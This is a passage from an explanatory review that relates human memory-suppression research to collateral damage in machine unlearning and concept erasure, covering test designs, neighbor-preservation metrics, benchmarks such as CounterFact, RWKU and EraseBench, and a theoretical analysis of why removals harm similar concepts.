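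Running the experiment in a laboratory does not guarantee that suppression will cause forgetting either. Wolsink and colleagues did so with trained experimenters and found a small effect that was significant by the usual test. But their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect versus no effect, did not support one. They had hoped response times would be a more sensitive measure, but people recalled suppressed words no more slowly than baseline words.

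Proponents and skeptics together planned a much larger replication, with about 4,000 people in 21 countries, which should help to settle the matter. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021), which describes the project, lists two versions of the instructions, one for avoiding the thought and one for replacing it. Van Schie (2026) presented the project at a psychology convention in Barcelona in May 2026, but no results seem to have been published yet. If the result is negative, the argument may well continue, because Nardo and Anderson have already said they did not review the final protocol and can't vouch for it.

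It is also unclear how much of the forgetting comes from suppression. In the standard task, people practice recalling some words while they suppress others, and recall practice can impair memory for other items on its own, as the fruit experiments showed. *Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering* (2024) compared 39 people who did the standard task with 40 who did it without recall practice. Only the first group forgot the suppressed words. Some of what looks like suppression-induced forgetting may therefore be a form of retrieval-induced forgetting, although 40 people are too few to rule out a small effect in the second group.

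Suppression probably causes some forgetting in healthy people who get clear instructions. The effect is likely around 6 points, so most suppressed memories survive.

### Direct suppression and thought substitution

People can keep a memory out of mind in two ways. In direct suppression, they stop recall and leave their mind blank. In thought substitution, they think of something else. For example, someone who has learned the pair "tomato–vest" might think of a clown whenever "tomato" appears.

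Benoit and Anderson (2012), in *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories*, assigned people to either direct suppression or substitution. Both groups recalled fewer suppressed words than baseline words when they saw the original cue, and the size of the loss did not differ detectably. But direct suppression came with more activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex and less in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to store and recall events. With substitution, activity in the hippocampus stayed level or rose.

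The two methods may also affect the memory differently. Substitution teaches people a new answer to "tomato", so "clown" may only block "vest", whereas direct suppression is supposed to weaken the memory itself. If so, an independent cue such as "dress v___" should bring back "vest" after substitution but not after direct suppression. Consistent with this, Clark and colleagues found that substitution caused more forgetting than direct suppression when the test used the original cue, and less when it used an independent one.

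The evidence from independent cues is weaker than that result suggests. Clark and colleagues found an average loss of 5 to 6 points, about the same as with the original cue. Stramaccia and colleagues included only four studies with such a test, none of which told people to suppress directly, and the average effect of 0.18 was not significant. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* (2018), Hulbert and Anderson split people by how much trauma they had experienced. With the original cue, sixteen attempts at suppression lowered recall in both groups in both experiments. With an independent cue, recall fell only in people with more past trauma, from 78% to 73% in one experiment and from 59% to 50% in the other. Among people with less trauma, it rose from 74% to 80% in the first experiment and stayed at 51% in the second.

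The same experiments give some idea of how forgetting grows with repeated attempts at suppression. In the first experiment, people with more past trauma recalled 81% of the words they had never suppressed, 76% of those they had suppressed once and 70% of those they had suppressed sixteen times, so nearly half the loss came from the first attempt. Clark and colleagues also found more forgetting with more repetitions when the test used the original cue, but Stramaccia and colleagues, with fewer studies, found no effect of repetition.

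### Parts and neighbors of the suppressed memory

Suppressing "vest" might also make it harder to recall "shirt". Few experiments seem to have tested this directly. The usual task can't reveal it because the final test covers only the words people learned, which are largely unrelated. A proper test would have people learn "shirt" with a different cue, suppress "vest", and then compare how well they recall "shirt" and an unrelated word, such as "hammer".

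The closest parallel is an experiment by Sakaki, Kuhbandner and colleagues (2014). They taught people to associate each cue with both an item to remember and a behavioral response. People then saw the cues and tried not to think of the paired items, without making any of the responses. Later they made the responses to those cues more slowly and less accurately, though nobody had asked them to suppress the responses. This happened only when the paired items were emotionally neutral. So suppressing a memory can impair something else linked to the same cue, but the two need not be related in meaning.

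Closeness in meaning might even protect a memory. Stramaccia and colleagues suggest that in thought substitution, a substitute closely related to the unwanted memory, such as "shirt" for "vest", may activate the memory and strengthen it. This would resemble how close ties between items protect them from retrieval-induced forgetting. But their suggestion is about how thinking of a neighbor affects the suppressed memory, and suppression could affect the neighbor quite differently.

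There is more evidence about the suppressed memory's own content. Some researchers use indirect tests, in which they don't ask people to recall the memory but check whether it influences what they do or think. Stramaccia and colleagues cite several that found suppression reduced this influence, including work by Wang, Luppi and colleagues (2019) on whether suppressed memories still shape later thoughts. If suppression had only cut the link between "tomato" and "vest", the word "vest" should have come to mind as easily as before in other settings.

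People who suppress a memory from their own lives can lose only part of it. In the versions of the task that Nardo and Anderson describe, people recall real events, learn a personal cue for each one, and then suppress some of them. In some studies people later described the suppressed events less specifically, and in others they had more trouble recalling central details, though one study was an exception. A person can evidently remember that an event happened but forget some of the details, and a test scored only as "recalled" or "forgotten" would miss this. Clark and colleagues found that suppression had a larger effect on personal memories and worries about the future than on words or pictures.

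### The amnesic shadow

The clearest collateral damage from suppression is to memory for things unrelated to the suppressed memory. Hippocampal activity drops during direct suppression. In *Inducing amnesia through systemic suppression*, Hulbert, Henson and Anderson (2016) reasoned that if people stop one memory by reducing activity across the whole hippocampus, they should also have trouble storing whatever else is happening at that moment.

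To test this, they ran the think/no-think task with word pairs and showed photographs between trials. Each photograph showed an object in an unlikely place, such as a peacock in a parking lot. People imagined how the object had got there and rated how hard it was to explain. Before and after each photograph, they judged whether digits were odd or even, so that the task just before a photograph was always the same and they could not keep thinking about the photograph afterwards. They did not know they would be tested on the photographs. At the end, they saw each setting and tried to recall the object.

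A photograph could have a suppression trial both before and after it, on only one side, or on neither. Hulbert and colleagues call these two doses, one dose and zero doses. In the first experiment, people recalled 42% fewer objects with two doses than with zero, so someone who would otherwise have recalled 50 of 100 objects would recall 29. The loss was 45% in the second experiment, which tested recall a day later, 25% in the third and 44% in the fifth. Across the experiments that tested recall immediately, one dose significantly reduced recall, and two doses reduced it further.

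Hulbert and colleagues limited their main analyses to the second half of each session because earlier brain scans had shown that people need practice before suppression lowers hippocampal activity. There was no reliable memory loss in the first half, but the loss grew steadily after that. The loss over a whole session is therefore smaller than 42 to 45%, though it might have grown further if the session had continued. The groups in the recall experiments were also small.

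Several of the experiments tested other explanations for the forgetting, such as that suppression might simply be tiring or distracting. The fourth experiment replaced suppression with a recall task that people found far more difficult than ordinary recall. They had to retrieve two words at once, compare them with a new one and sometimes update their memory, but this did not harm their memory for the neighboring items. Distraction also can't easily explain why people forgot photographs they had finished looking at just before a suppression trial.

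The fifth experiment tested whether the recall trials had helped memory rather than suppression harming it, since a photograph with zero doses of suppression sat between two recall trials. It added a comparison group that only rehearsed nonsense words. People remembered significantly less than this group when suppression trials surrounded a photograph. Recall trials seemed to help a little, though not reliably, so part of the 44% may still reflect that benefit.

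The loss depended heavily on how people kept the memory out of mind. In the third experiment, those who used direct suppression showed the 25% loss, while those who thought of a substitute recalled 2% more objects with two doses than with zero, which is effectively no change. Both groups were trying to avoid a memory, so the intention to avoid it does not cause the loss. Substitution looks like the safer way to forget one thing without losing others.

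The sixth experiment examined what people lose. Participants saw single words or pictures and judged either whether each was alive or whether it was pleasant. Later, they recognized the items equally well however many suppression trials had surrounded them, but the suppression trials made it harder to remember which judgment they had made. Their memory for the context in which they had seen an item was worse, which a recognition test alone would not have detected.

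The last experiment used brain scans to look for the cause. People whose hippocampal activity fell more during the task forgot more about the circumstances (a correlation of 0.55). This is the weakest part of the evidence, because only 18 people took part and the fall in hippocampal activity was only borderline significant.

This kind of damage spreads by closeness in time rather than in meaning, so people forget the peacock because of when they saw it. Hulbert and colleagues deliberately chose photographs unrelated to the suppressed words, so the experiments can't show whether related photographs would have been forgotten more. The photographs are controls rather than neighbors, and forgetting them is general damage confined to a short period. Baseline pairs are spared because they don't appear while people are suppressing.

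### Older memories in the shadow

Suppression can also make people forget memories they formed earlier, if something reactivates those memories around the time of suppression. In *Inducing forgetting of unwanted memories through subliminal reactivation*, Zhu, Anderson and Wang (2022) had 40 people learn to associate unpleasant scenes with both pictures of objects and words. People then suppressed a separate set of neutral words. Between two suppression trials, a program flashed one of the objects for about 17 milliseconds at a time, hidden among visual noise.

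People later had more trouble recalling the scenes paired with these objects than scenes whose objects had not appeared. Flashing the objects between two recall trials made no reliable difference. Recall was also worse when the cue was the word, which served as an independent cue. This effect was clearer (p = 0.003) than the one with the object as the cue (p = 0.057), which suggests that the memory of the scene was impaired and not just its link to the object.

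It is less certain that people saw none of the hidden objects. In a check at the end, they could not tell old hidden objects from new ones better than chance, but they still said they had seen some of the hidden objects. When Zhu and colleagues excluded those objects, the loss remained when the word was the cue. When the object was the cue, people still recalled less of what the scenes were about, but the drop in the number of scenes they could identify was no longer significant. This doubt matters little for collateral forgetting, since showing the objects openly caused a similar loss.

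The result suggests one way related memories could still be weakened. Trying not to think about one event may remind someone of a similar one, and that second memory would then be active just when hippocampal activity is low. This is a guess, because both studies used unrelated material. Anderson is an author of both studies, so a replication by an independent group would be valuable.

### How long the losses last

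The shadow lasts at least a day, since the 45% loss came from a test 24 hours after the suppression. The evidence over longer periods comes from a study of autobiographical memories by Noreen and MacLeod, which Nardo and Anderson describe. People forgot more about the events they had suppressed when tested right away, but showed no detectable loss a few months later or after a year. By then the benefit of practicing other memories had also disappeared. The suppressed memories may have recovered, or the baseline memories may have faded to the same level.

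## How to test whether neighboring concepts were harmed

Psychologists rarely test a memory before the practice phase, because the test would itself be practice. Testing a model doesn't change its weights, so a developer can run the same test before and after a removal. The test still needs controls, as the memory experiments did. A full test has six steps:

1. List the targets and decide where each one ends. If the target is "car", then "red car" needs testing too, as *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues.
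2. Choose the neighbors, and choose controls that are unrelated to every target.
3. Write direct prompts that name a target, indirect prompts that evoke it without naming it, and prompts that name each neighbor and control.
4. Run all the prompts on the original model.
5. Remove the targets and run the same prompts again with the same settings.
6. Compare the results with those of the original model and, if one exists, the retrained reference.

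Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, use nearly this design to compare thirteen ways of erasing concepts from image generators. To write indirect prompts for "horse", they find words that often appear with it in picture captions, such as "jockey" and "racetrack", and use those words without "horse". They also reuse each picture's seed, the number that fixes its starting noise, so that differences between the pictures made before and after the removal are due to the removal and not to chance.

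Indirect prompts need a baseline too. The original generator drew a recognizable horse for 75.5% of the indirect horse prompts, but a castle for only 9.5% of the indirect castle prompts. The castle prompts are therefore a poor test of whether a method has removed castles. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that newer evaluations also vary the wording, style and setting of prompts, which makes it harder for a method to pass by handling only one phrasing.

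The test's precision also depends on the number of pictures. Wang and colleagues generate 50 per neighbor. If 80% of them are recognizable, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Pooling five such neighbors reduces it to about 5 points.

### Choosing neighbors

The simplest way to choose which neighbors to test is to use human categories. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, picked four neighbors for each of eight celebrities. For Barack Obama they chose Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln. Such lists are easy to justify, but they can miss concepts that are linked only within the model, for example by a shared first name.

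Text similarity can find some of those links. Shivam and colleagues compared the representations of 100 celebrities' names in the generator's text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors. This let them check 13 of their hand-picked neighbors. The average of one divided by each neighbor's similarity rank was 0.487, close to the 0.5 that would result if every neighbor ranked second, although such an average can hide a few low ranks. The hand-picked lists were evidently sensible but incomplete.

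Text similarity misses resemblances that arise only during image generation. In FLUX, a newer image generator, Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between the text representations of their five targets and those of other concepts. Yet erasing "dog", "cat" or "castle" cut recognition of the neighbors to between 36% and 41% of its original level, while the controls stayed above 95%.

A third way is to measure distance between concepts inside the model. Wang and colleagues took ten candidates for each target, recorded the generator's internal activations halfway through image generation, and kept the candidates closest to the target on average. For "cat" they kept kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah, but not lion or jaguar. This method can only choose among candidates already listed, and its results depend on the layer measured. In five of the six layers they examined, castles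 overlapped with their neighbors less than cats did, but in the other one they overlapped slightly more.

Distance also can't show whether a concept is a neighbor or part of the target. Wang and colleagues treat kittens as a neighbor of "cat" and Labradors as a neighbor of "dog", but Labradors are dogs, and a developer who erases dogs presumably wants them gone too. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) instead lists "kitten" as a synonym that should disappear along with "cat". Losing the ability to draw kittens would count as damage by one standard and success by the other, so it's worth checking the neighbor list before trusting any score.

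All three approaches can miss broader categories when a developer removes many people. "Person" may be fairly close to each of a hundred celebrities but not among the five closest to any of them, because other celebrities are closer. The developer has to add it by hand, along with related prompts such as "businessman", "formal portrait" and "person on city street", which Shivam and colleagues use. But their scores on these prompts are averages over separate tests of eight targets, so they don't show whether a model can still draw a person after a hundred removals.

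### Neighbor preservation, control preservation and the gap

Wang and colleagues measure the damage as a fraction of what the original model could do. Let $A_0(c)$ be the original model's accuracy on concept $c$ and $A_1(c)$ its accuracy after the removal. With $N$ as the set of neighbors and $C$ as the set of controls,

$$\mathrm{NP}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}\frac{A_1(c)}{A_0(c)},\qquad \mathrm{CP}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{A_1(c)}{A_0(c)},\qquad \mathrm{Gap}=\mathrm{CP}-\mathrm{NP}$$

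NP is neighbor preservation and CP is control preservation. A positive gap means that the neighbors lost more than the controls.

In a hypothetical example, a developer removes 100 celebrities from an image generator and tests 1,000 concepts that it should still be able to draw. Thirty of these concepts are neighbors of the removed celebrities.

| Invented example | Concepts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share preserved |
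|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | 30 | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| Unrelated concepts (controls) | 970 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 89.1% | 99% |

Average accuracy falls by less than a point, which could be mistaken for noise, but accuracy on the neighbors falls by a third. The gap between preservation of neighbors and preservation of other concepts is 33 points. If accuracy on everything had fallen to 60%, neighbor preservation would still be 67%, but the gap would be zero because other concepts would be damaged equally.

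The gap between control and neighbor preservation is misleading on its own. After STEREO, an aggressive erasure method, removed horses, control preservation was 27% and neighbor preservation was 15%, a gap of 12 points. With ESD, a gentler method, they were 97% and 81%, a gap of 16 points. STEREO would look better by the gap alone, even though it badly damaged the generator overall.

Ratios are also misleading when the original model did poorly on a concept. A neighbor that goes from 10% to 15% has a ratio of 150%, which in an average cancels out the 50% of another neighbor that falls from 90% to 45%. Before the removal, a developer should therefore exclude from the test any concepts that the original model can't handle.

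If a retrained reference exists, it splits the loss in two:

$$A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}=(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}})+(A_{\text{retrained}}-A_{\text{unlearned}})$$

Suppose the original model scores 90% on a neighboring concept, the retrained model 80%, and the unlearned model 60%. Retraining would have lowered the score by 10 points anyway, so the other 20 points of the drop are collateral forgetting as Dolgova and Stich use the term. They also compare the models' predictions on each example, because an unlearned model can match the retrained one on average and still differ sharply on particular images.

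### Tests for language models

CounterFact, a test collection by Meng and colleagues, contains 21,919 records, each with a false fact to insert and ten neighborhood prompts. These prompts are about other subjects that share the old answer. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, one prompt might be about the Louvre's location. The model passes if it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome".

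This choice of neighbors made a large difference. When Meng and colleagues inserted facts into GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning, the share of neighborhood prompts it passed fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Accuracy on an older test, which checks a randomly chosen fact, fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The two tests score answers differently, but testing only random facts would have shown almost no damage.

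CounterFact misses some kinds of damage. Its neighborhood test compares only two answers, so a model that now places the Louvre in London passes as long as "Paris" remains more likely than "Rome". The neighborhood prompts also don't cover other facts about the edited subject. After one edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. Meng and colleagues found this kind of damage easier to spot by reading the model's output than to measure.

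*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the test stricter by putting the edited statement before each neighborhood prompt. For example, the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might come before a question about where the Louvre is. The added statement could also cause errors in an unedited model, so this version needs its own baseline from the unedited model.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of knowledge about 200 famous people. Its 11,379 neighbor questions come from the links on each person's Wikipedia page, filtered by popularity and by a language model. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but remember who played Jack Torrance in the film. Some questions are ordinary, and others are sentences with a blank to fill in. The score is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear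 in the model's response.

One of the methods that Jin and colleagues tried was to train Llama 3, an openly available language model, to say that it doesn't know the answer to questions about the target. These are the scores, averaged over 100 people whom they removed one at a time:

| | Before | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Target, ordinary questions | 76.4 | 13.4 |
| Target, fill in the blank | 85.9 | 72.7 |
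| Neighbors, ordinary questions | 85.3 | 45.6 |
| Neighbors, fill in the blank | 95.6 | 86.9 |
| MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam | 65.7 | 65.4 |

The model could still fill in most of the blanks, so much of its apparent forgetting was probably refusal. If it had been tested only with ordinary questions, it would have seemed to have forgotten most of what it knew about the target and nearly half of what it knew about the neighbors. A user who asks a normal question about a neighbor doesn't get the answer in either case, but teaching a model when not to refuse should be easier than restoring lost knowledge.

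MMLU is a poor control here because a model can't refuse a multiple-choice question when it is scored on which option it rates most likely. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended questions, rose from 53.5 to 59.3, but each question came after six worked examples, which may have made the model more likely to answer. Questions about unrelated people, in the same format as the neighbor questions, would have been a fairer comparison.

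### Tests for image generators

EraseBench, by Amara and colleagues, covers more than 100 concepts and four kinds of relation between a target and its neighbors. The neighbors include animals that look like the target, artists with a similar style, and the other half of a familiar pair, such as the moon when the target is the sun. The fourth kind is called "subset-superset", but its example erases "goldfish" and tests guppies and koi. Those are other kinds of fish, so the example doesn't test whether the generator can still draw the broader concept, "fish".

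An automatic classifier recognized 85% of the original generator's pictures of visually similar neighbors. After erasure, this rate fell to between 64% and 66% with four of the five methods, and to 83% with the fifth, UCE. The rate for neighboring artists fell further, from 69% to between 23% and 61%. The main scores cover only related concepts, so they don't measure how much of the loss was general.

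Amara and colleagues also measured picture quality and found damage that recognition had missed. A tiger, for example, can be recognizable and still have misplaced legs. UCE had done best on recognition, but after it erased "cat", a score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 88 to 72 on the neighbors. Eleven people who compared pictures from before and after UCE's erasures also tended to prefer the originals.

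Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, test much closer neighbors, such as other breeds of dog. They generate images of each concept with the original model, pass them through a separate image encoder and keep the five concepts whose average encodings are most similar to the erased concept's. This finds concepts that look alike but would probably miss those related in other ways, such as the sun and the moon.

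After ESD erased one breed, a classifier recognized only 20% to 34% of the pictures of neighboring breeds. In a separate test on ten unrelated classes, including churches and golf balls, ESD reduced accuracy on the other classes from 86%–91% to 61%–73%. ESD had damaged the model generally, but it hurt close neighbors far more. Thakral and colleagues found that ESD began to fail on neighbors at about 78% similarity to the target, while SPM, a gentler method, began to fail only at about 90%. A developer should test neighbors at several levels of similarity, because testing only distant ones could make the two methods look equally safe.

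### Common errors of interpretation

A test can mistake a garbled picture for successful forgetting. Wang and colleagues' classifier has to choose one of 65 labels for every picture, so if the model produces a smear when asked for a horse and the classifier labels it "volcano", the test counts the horse as forgotten. Tests should therefore count unusable pictures separately. Shivam and colleagues report how often a face detector found no face, which was 20.8% of the time for targets and 3.4% for neighbors. Their similarity scores cover only the faces it did find, so they probably make the neighbors look somewhat better preserved than they are.

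Even an accurate classifier may be poor at telling neighboring concepts apart. Wang and colleagues' classifier recognized 97% of the targets in a check on 500 labeled pictures, but the check covered dogs, cats, bears, horses and castles, and telling a horse from a castle is much easier than telling a mare from a pony. People can also judge quite differently from classifiers. Thakral and colleagues combine erasure and neighbor accuracy into one score. Their own method scored 95 to 99 when the classifier judged it, but only 59 when 40 people did.

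Scores are also inflated when the neighbors in the test were part of the training. Thakral and colleagues' method trains the generator to preserve five neighbors and is then scored on the same five, so its accuracy of about 90% or more is weak evidence that it preserves other neighbors. *RepSelect* (2026) uses RWKU neighbor questions about the same ten people whose passages served as retain data. *GONE* (2026) builds its retain set from RWKU's tests of general ability, which makes those tests unreliable as controls but doesn't affect the neighbor questions.

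Dolgova and Stich prove for a simple model that further training on the retain set can make it match the retrained reference again on every example in that set, while nearby examples outside it remain wrong. The remedy is to split the neighbors into two groups at the start, use only one for training, and keep the other for testing.

### Borrowing from memory experiments

Control concepts are often easier for the generator to get right than neighbors are. Wang and colleagues' controls include cactuses and jellyfish, which are hard to confuse with anything, whereas the neighbors of "horse" include mules. Dividing each concept's accuracy after removal by its original accuracy only partly corrects for this, since a concept that the generator could barely produce before the removal may also be easier to damage.

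The fruit experiments solved this problem by using the same words sometimes as rivals and sometimes as baselines. A developer can do this with two copies of the original model, erasing "horse" from one and "castle" from the other, then testing donkeys and fortresses in both. Donkeys are neighbors in the first copy and controls in the second, so any difference between the copies can't come from donkeys being hard to draw. The two removals should be about equally strong, and the groups of concepts must be unrelated, because overlap can hide the damage, as it did in Oram and MacLeod's network.

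Independent cues are just as useful for testing a model. If a generator can't draw Bill Murray after a developer removes Bill Clinton, the developer can ask for the star of *Groundhog Day* instead. The original generator must pass this test, or a failure doesn't show that the removal did any harm. Wang and colleagues write such prompts only for targets, but they are equally necessary for testing neighbors.

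However, a description may not be an independent cue. Shivam and colleagues found that "CEO of Tesla" produced a signal for Elon Musk in the text encoder that was 63% as strong as the one his name produced. Psychologists worry that someone given a new cue will think back to the old one, and a generator may likewise process a description partly through the same damaged representation as the name. A successful picture is therefore good evidence that the knowledge survives, but a failure does not show that it is gone.

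## Why the damage falls on neighboring concepts

Removing an item from a model changes weights that the model also uses for other items. A neighboring concept's representation points in nearly the same direction as the target's, so changing the model's response to the target also changes its response to the neighbor. Dolgova and Stich worked out the size of this effect for simple models and then measured it in an image classifier.

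### Deleting one example

In linear regression, the model's prediction for an example is $\theta\cdot x$, the inner product of the weights $\theta$ and the representation $x$, calculated like the top of the cosine formula. Suppose a developer wants to remove one example $x_f$, whose right answer is $y_f$. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards, so each step raises the error on that example instead of lowering it. With squared error, one step is

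$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+2\eta\,r_t\,x_f,\qquad r_t=\theta_t\cdot x_f-y_f$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r_t$ is the current error on the deleted example. The weights only ever move along the arrow $x_f$. For a kept example $x_q$, the prediction therefore changes by $2\eta\,r_t\,(x_q\cdot x_f)$. If the two arrows are at a right angle, the inner product is zero and the prediction stays the same.

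Each step also multiplies the error on the deleted example by $1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$, so later steps are larger than earlier ones. Dolgova and Stich add up $T$ steps, average over the noise in the data, and compare the result with the retrained reference. The extra squared error on the kept example is

$$(x_q\cdot x_f)^2\,c\,\sigma^2+\text{a small remainder},\qquad c=\left(\frac{(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T-1}{\|x_f\|^2}\right)^2$$

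Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and the remainder shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Since $c$ is the same for every kept example, differences in damage come only from the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity if all the vectors have length 1. The damage is then $0.81\,c\,\sigma^2$ for a neighbor with a similarity of 0.9 and $0.09\,c\,\sigma^2$, one ninth as much, for one with a similarity of 0.3. Because the inner product is squared, a similarity of −0.9 is as harmful as 0.9, so a search for the most similar items would miss some of the items at risk.

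The damage also grows quickly with the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.05 and arrows of length 1, $c$ is about 2.5 after 10 steps and 33 after 20, so doubling the steps makes the damage about 13 times worse. Retraining without one example out of thousands would barely change the model, so almost all of the damage comes from changing the model more than removing the example requires.

### Deleting many examples

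For larger forget sets, Dolgova and Stich analyze random labeling, which trains the model on the deleted examples with labels chosen by coin flip. Their model here is a yes-or-no classifier that turns the score $\theta\cdot x$ into a probability of yes. A score of 0 gives 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

Every update is a combination of the deleted examples' arrows, so it can move the weights only within the span of the forget set, meaning the directions one can reach by stretching those arrows and adding them together. A neighbor is exposed through its projection onto that span, which is the part of its arrow that lies in those directions, much like a shadow on a floor. The projection is a mixture of the deleted examples, with an amount $\alpha_i$ of each. Leaving aside weight decay, a routine shrinking of all weights during training, the neighbor's score differs from its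 score in the retrained model by

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\Delta s_i$$

where $\Delta s_i$ is the change in the score of deleted example $i$. In other words, the neighbor inherits the changes to the deleted examples in the same proportions in which they make up its shadow. The proof assumes that each representation has at least as many numbers as there are training examples, and that the model fits all of them exactly. Under those conditions, the original and retrained models give the same score to every kept training example, so both standards of damage agree.

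A hypothetical example using the formula, not an experimental result, illustrates what might happen as a list of targets gets longer. Suppose a neighbor's arrow is (½, ½, ½, ½), spread equally over four perpendicular directions, and each target lies along one of them. Each removal lowers its target's score from 4 to 0, which lowers the neighbor's score by 2.

| Targets removed | Share of the neighbor's squared length exposed | Neighbor's score | Probability of the right answer |
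|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 99% |
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | 27% |

Each removal lowers the score by the same amount, but the probability barely falls at first and then falls sharply. A trial with one target would have found a loss of 4 points, which could not have predicted the effect of removing two more. The example assumes that all the targets' scores move in the same direction. If some rose and others fell, their effects on the neighbor would partly cancel.

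A target that nearly duplicates an earlier one adds much less damage. Suppose the second target is (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0), which has a similarity of 0.96 to the first. Lowering the first target's score by 4 has already lowered the second's by 3.84. Removing the remaining 0.16 lowers the neighbor's score by only another 0.29, compared with 2 for a perpendicular target. The near-duplicate exposes the same 50% of the neighbor's squared length as a perpendicular target would, but that share measures how much of the neighbor a removal could move, not how much it does move. By this reasoning, removing ten photographs of one person should harm a neighbor less than removing ten different people, so the number of items removed is a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows how varied they are.

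### Why training on retained data does not fully repair it

Many methods also train on the retain set while they remove the forget set. This can repair the retained examples but not unseen ones nearby, and a case with two couches shows why.

Suppose a retained couch has the representation (1, 0) and a score of 5, and a deleted couch has the representation (0.6, 0.8). A model retrained on the first couch alone has weights (5, 0). It scores the deleted couch at 3, a probability of 95%, because the two couches look alike. Unlearning with random labels pushes that score to 0. The weights that give 5 for the retained couch and 0 for the deleted one are (5, −3.75). A new photograph halfway between the two, at (0.8, 0.4), scores 4 under the retrained model and 2.5 under the unlearned one. More training on the retained couch can't correct this, because that couch's score is already right.

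Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to the random labels assigned to the forget set. After a correct removal, the model would still classify a deleted picture of a couch as a couch with fairly high confidence. Training on random labels instead makes its prediction uncertain, and that error spreads to nearby concepts. If Dolgova and Stich are right, developers should choose better labels for the forget set rather than rely on more training with retained data.

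### The couch experiment

Dolgova and Stich tested this in a real network using the couch deletion described earlier, which removes half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, an image collection with a hundred classes. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Model | All retained pictures | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
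|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed if the deleted pictures had never been in the training data. It came within 0.3 points of the retrained reference over all retained pictures, closer than any other method, but fell 25 points short on the retained pictures of couches. Those make up about half a percent of the retained pictures, so a 25-point loss on them lowers the overall average by little more than a tenth of a point.

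Influence unlearning did not remove the deleted pictures well either. The model still recognized 71% of them, compared with 75% of the retained couches. Gradient ascent left the model slightly worse on the retained couches than on the deleted ones. Both methods mostly made the model worse at couches in general.

Part of the damage may come from how Dolgova and Stich chose each method's settings. They picked the settings that removed the most, as long as the model still recognized over 70% of the retained couches and 90% of all retained pictures. That rule allows accuracy on the couches to fall by almost 30 points, so a developer with stricter limits would probably do less damage but remove less.

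The damage extended beyond couches. Across all retained and new pictures, the more similar a picture was to the deleted ones, the further accuracy fell below the retrained model's. In a separate test on handwritten digits, deleting the nines did the most harm to the digits the model represented most like a nine.

The losses varied widely between classes. When Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the oak tree pictures, influence unlearning left the model unable to recognize any of the other half, but when they deleted half of the road pictures, accuracy on the rest fell by only 2 points. Deleting more pictures also increased the losses. After they deleted 90% of the couch pictures with influence unlearning, the model recognized 18% of the remaining ones, compared with 99% for the retrained reference model, although its accuracy on all retained pictures was still 98%.

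### A local teacher

The ideal labels for the deleted couches are the retrained model's own predictions, but anyone who has those has already retrained. Dolgova and Stich approximate them with a method they call local teacher distillation:

1. Find the 1,000 retained pictures whose representations are closest to the average deleted couch.
2. Train a small, cheap network, the teacher, on those pictures alone.
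3. Run the teacher on the deleted couches and record the probabilities it gives to each class.
4. Train the original model on the retained pictures with their true labels and on the deleted ones with the teacher's probabilities.

The teacher was never trained on the deleted couches, so it classifies them roughly as a retrained model would. It recognized 47.9% of them, and the retrained reference recognized 47.4%. The unlearned model scored 2 points below the reference on retained couches, and the whole procedure took under four minutes instead of 26.

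The teacher has to learn from close neighbors. When Dolgova and Stich trained it on random retained pictures, it recognized almost none of the deleted couches, and the final model recognized only 20% of them, compared with 47% after retraining. The teacher also has to start from the raw pictures. A version that used the original model's representations recognized 98.5% of the deleted couches, because those representations had been shaped by the deleted pictures, which were not supposed to influence the teacher.

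The remedy is incomplete. The model was still 6.6 points below the reference on new couches, and it lost 23 points on the retained couches after 90% of the couches were deleted. Averaging the forget set into a single vector also makes sense only when its members are alike. To remove a hundred celebrities, a developer would need to cluster the targets and perhaps train several teachers, which Dolgova and Stich propose but did not test.

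### Do language models behave the same way?

Language models show a similar pattern. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning harmed retained examples more when their representations were closer to the forget set. *GONE* reports a 10% gap in the probability of the right answer between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the targets and the quarter least similar.

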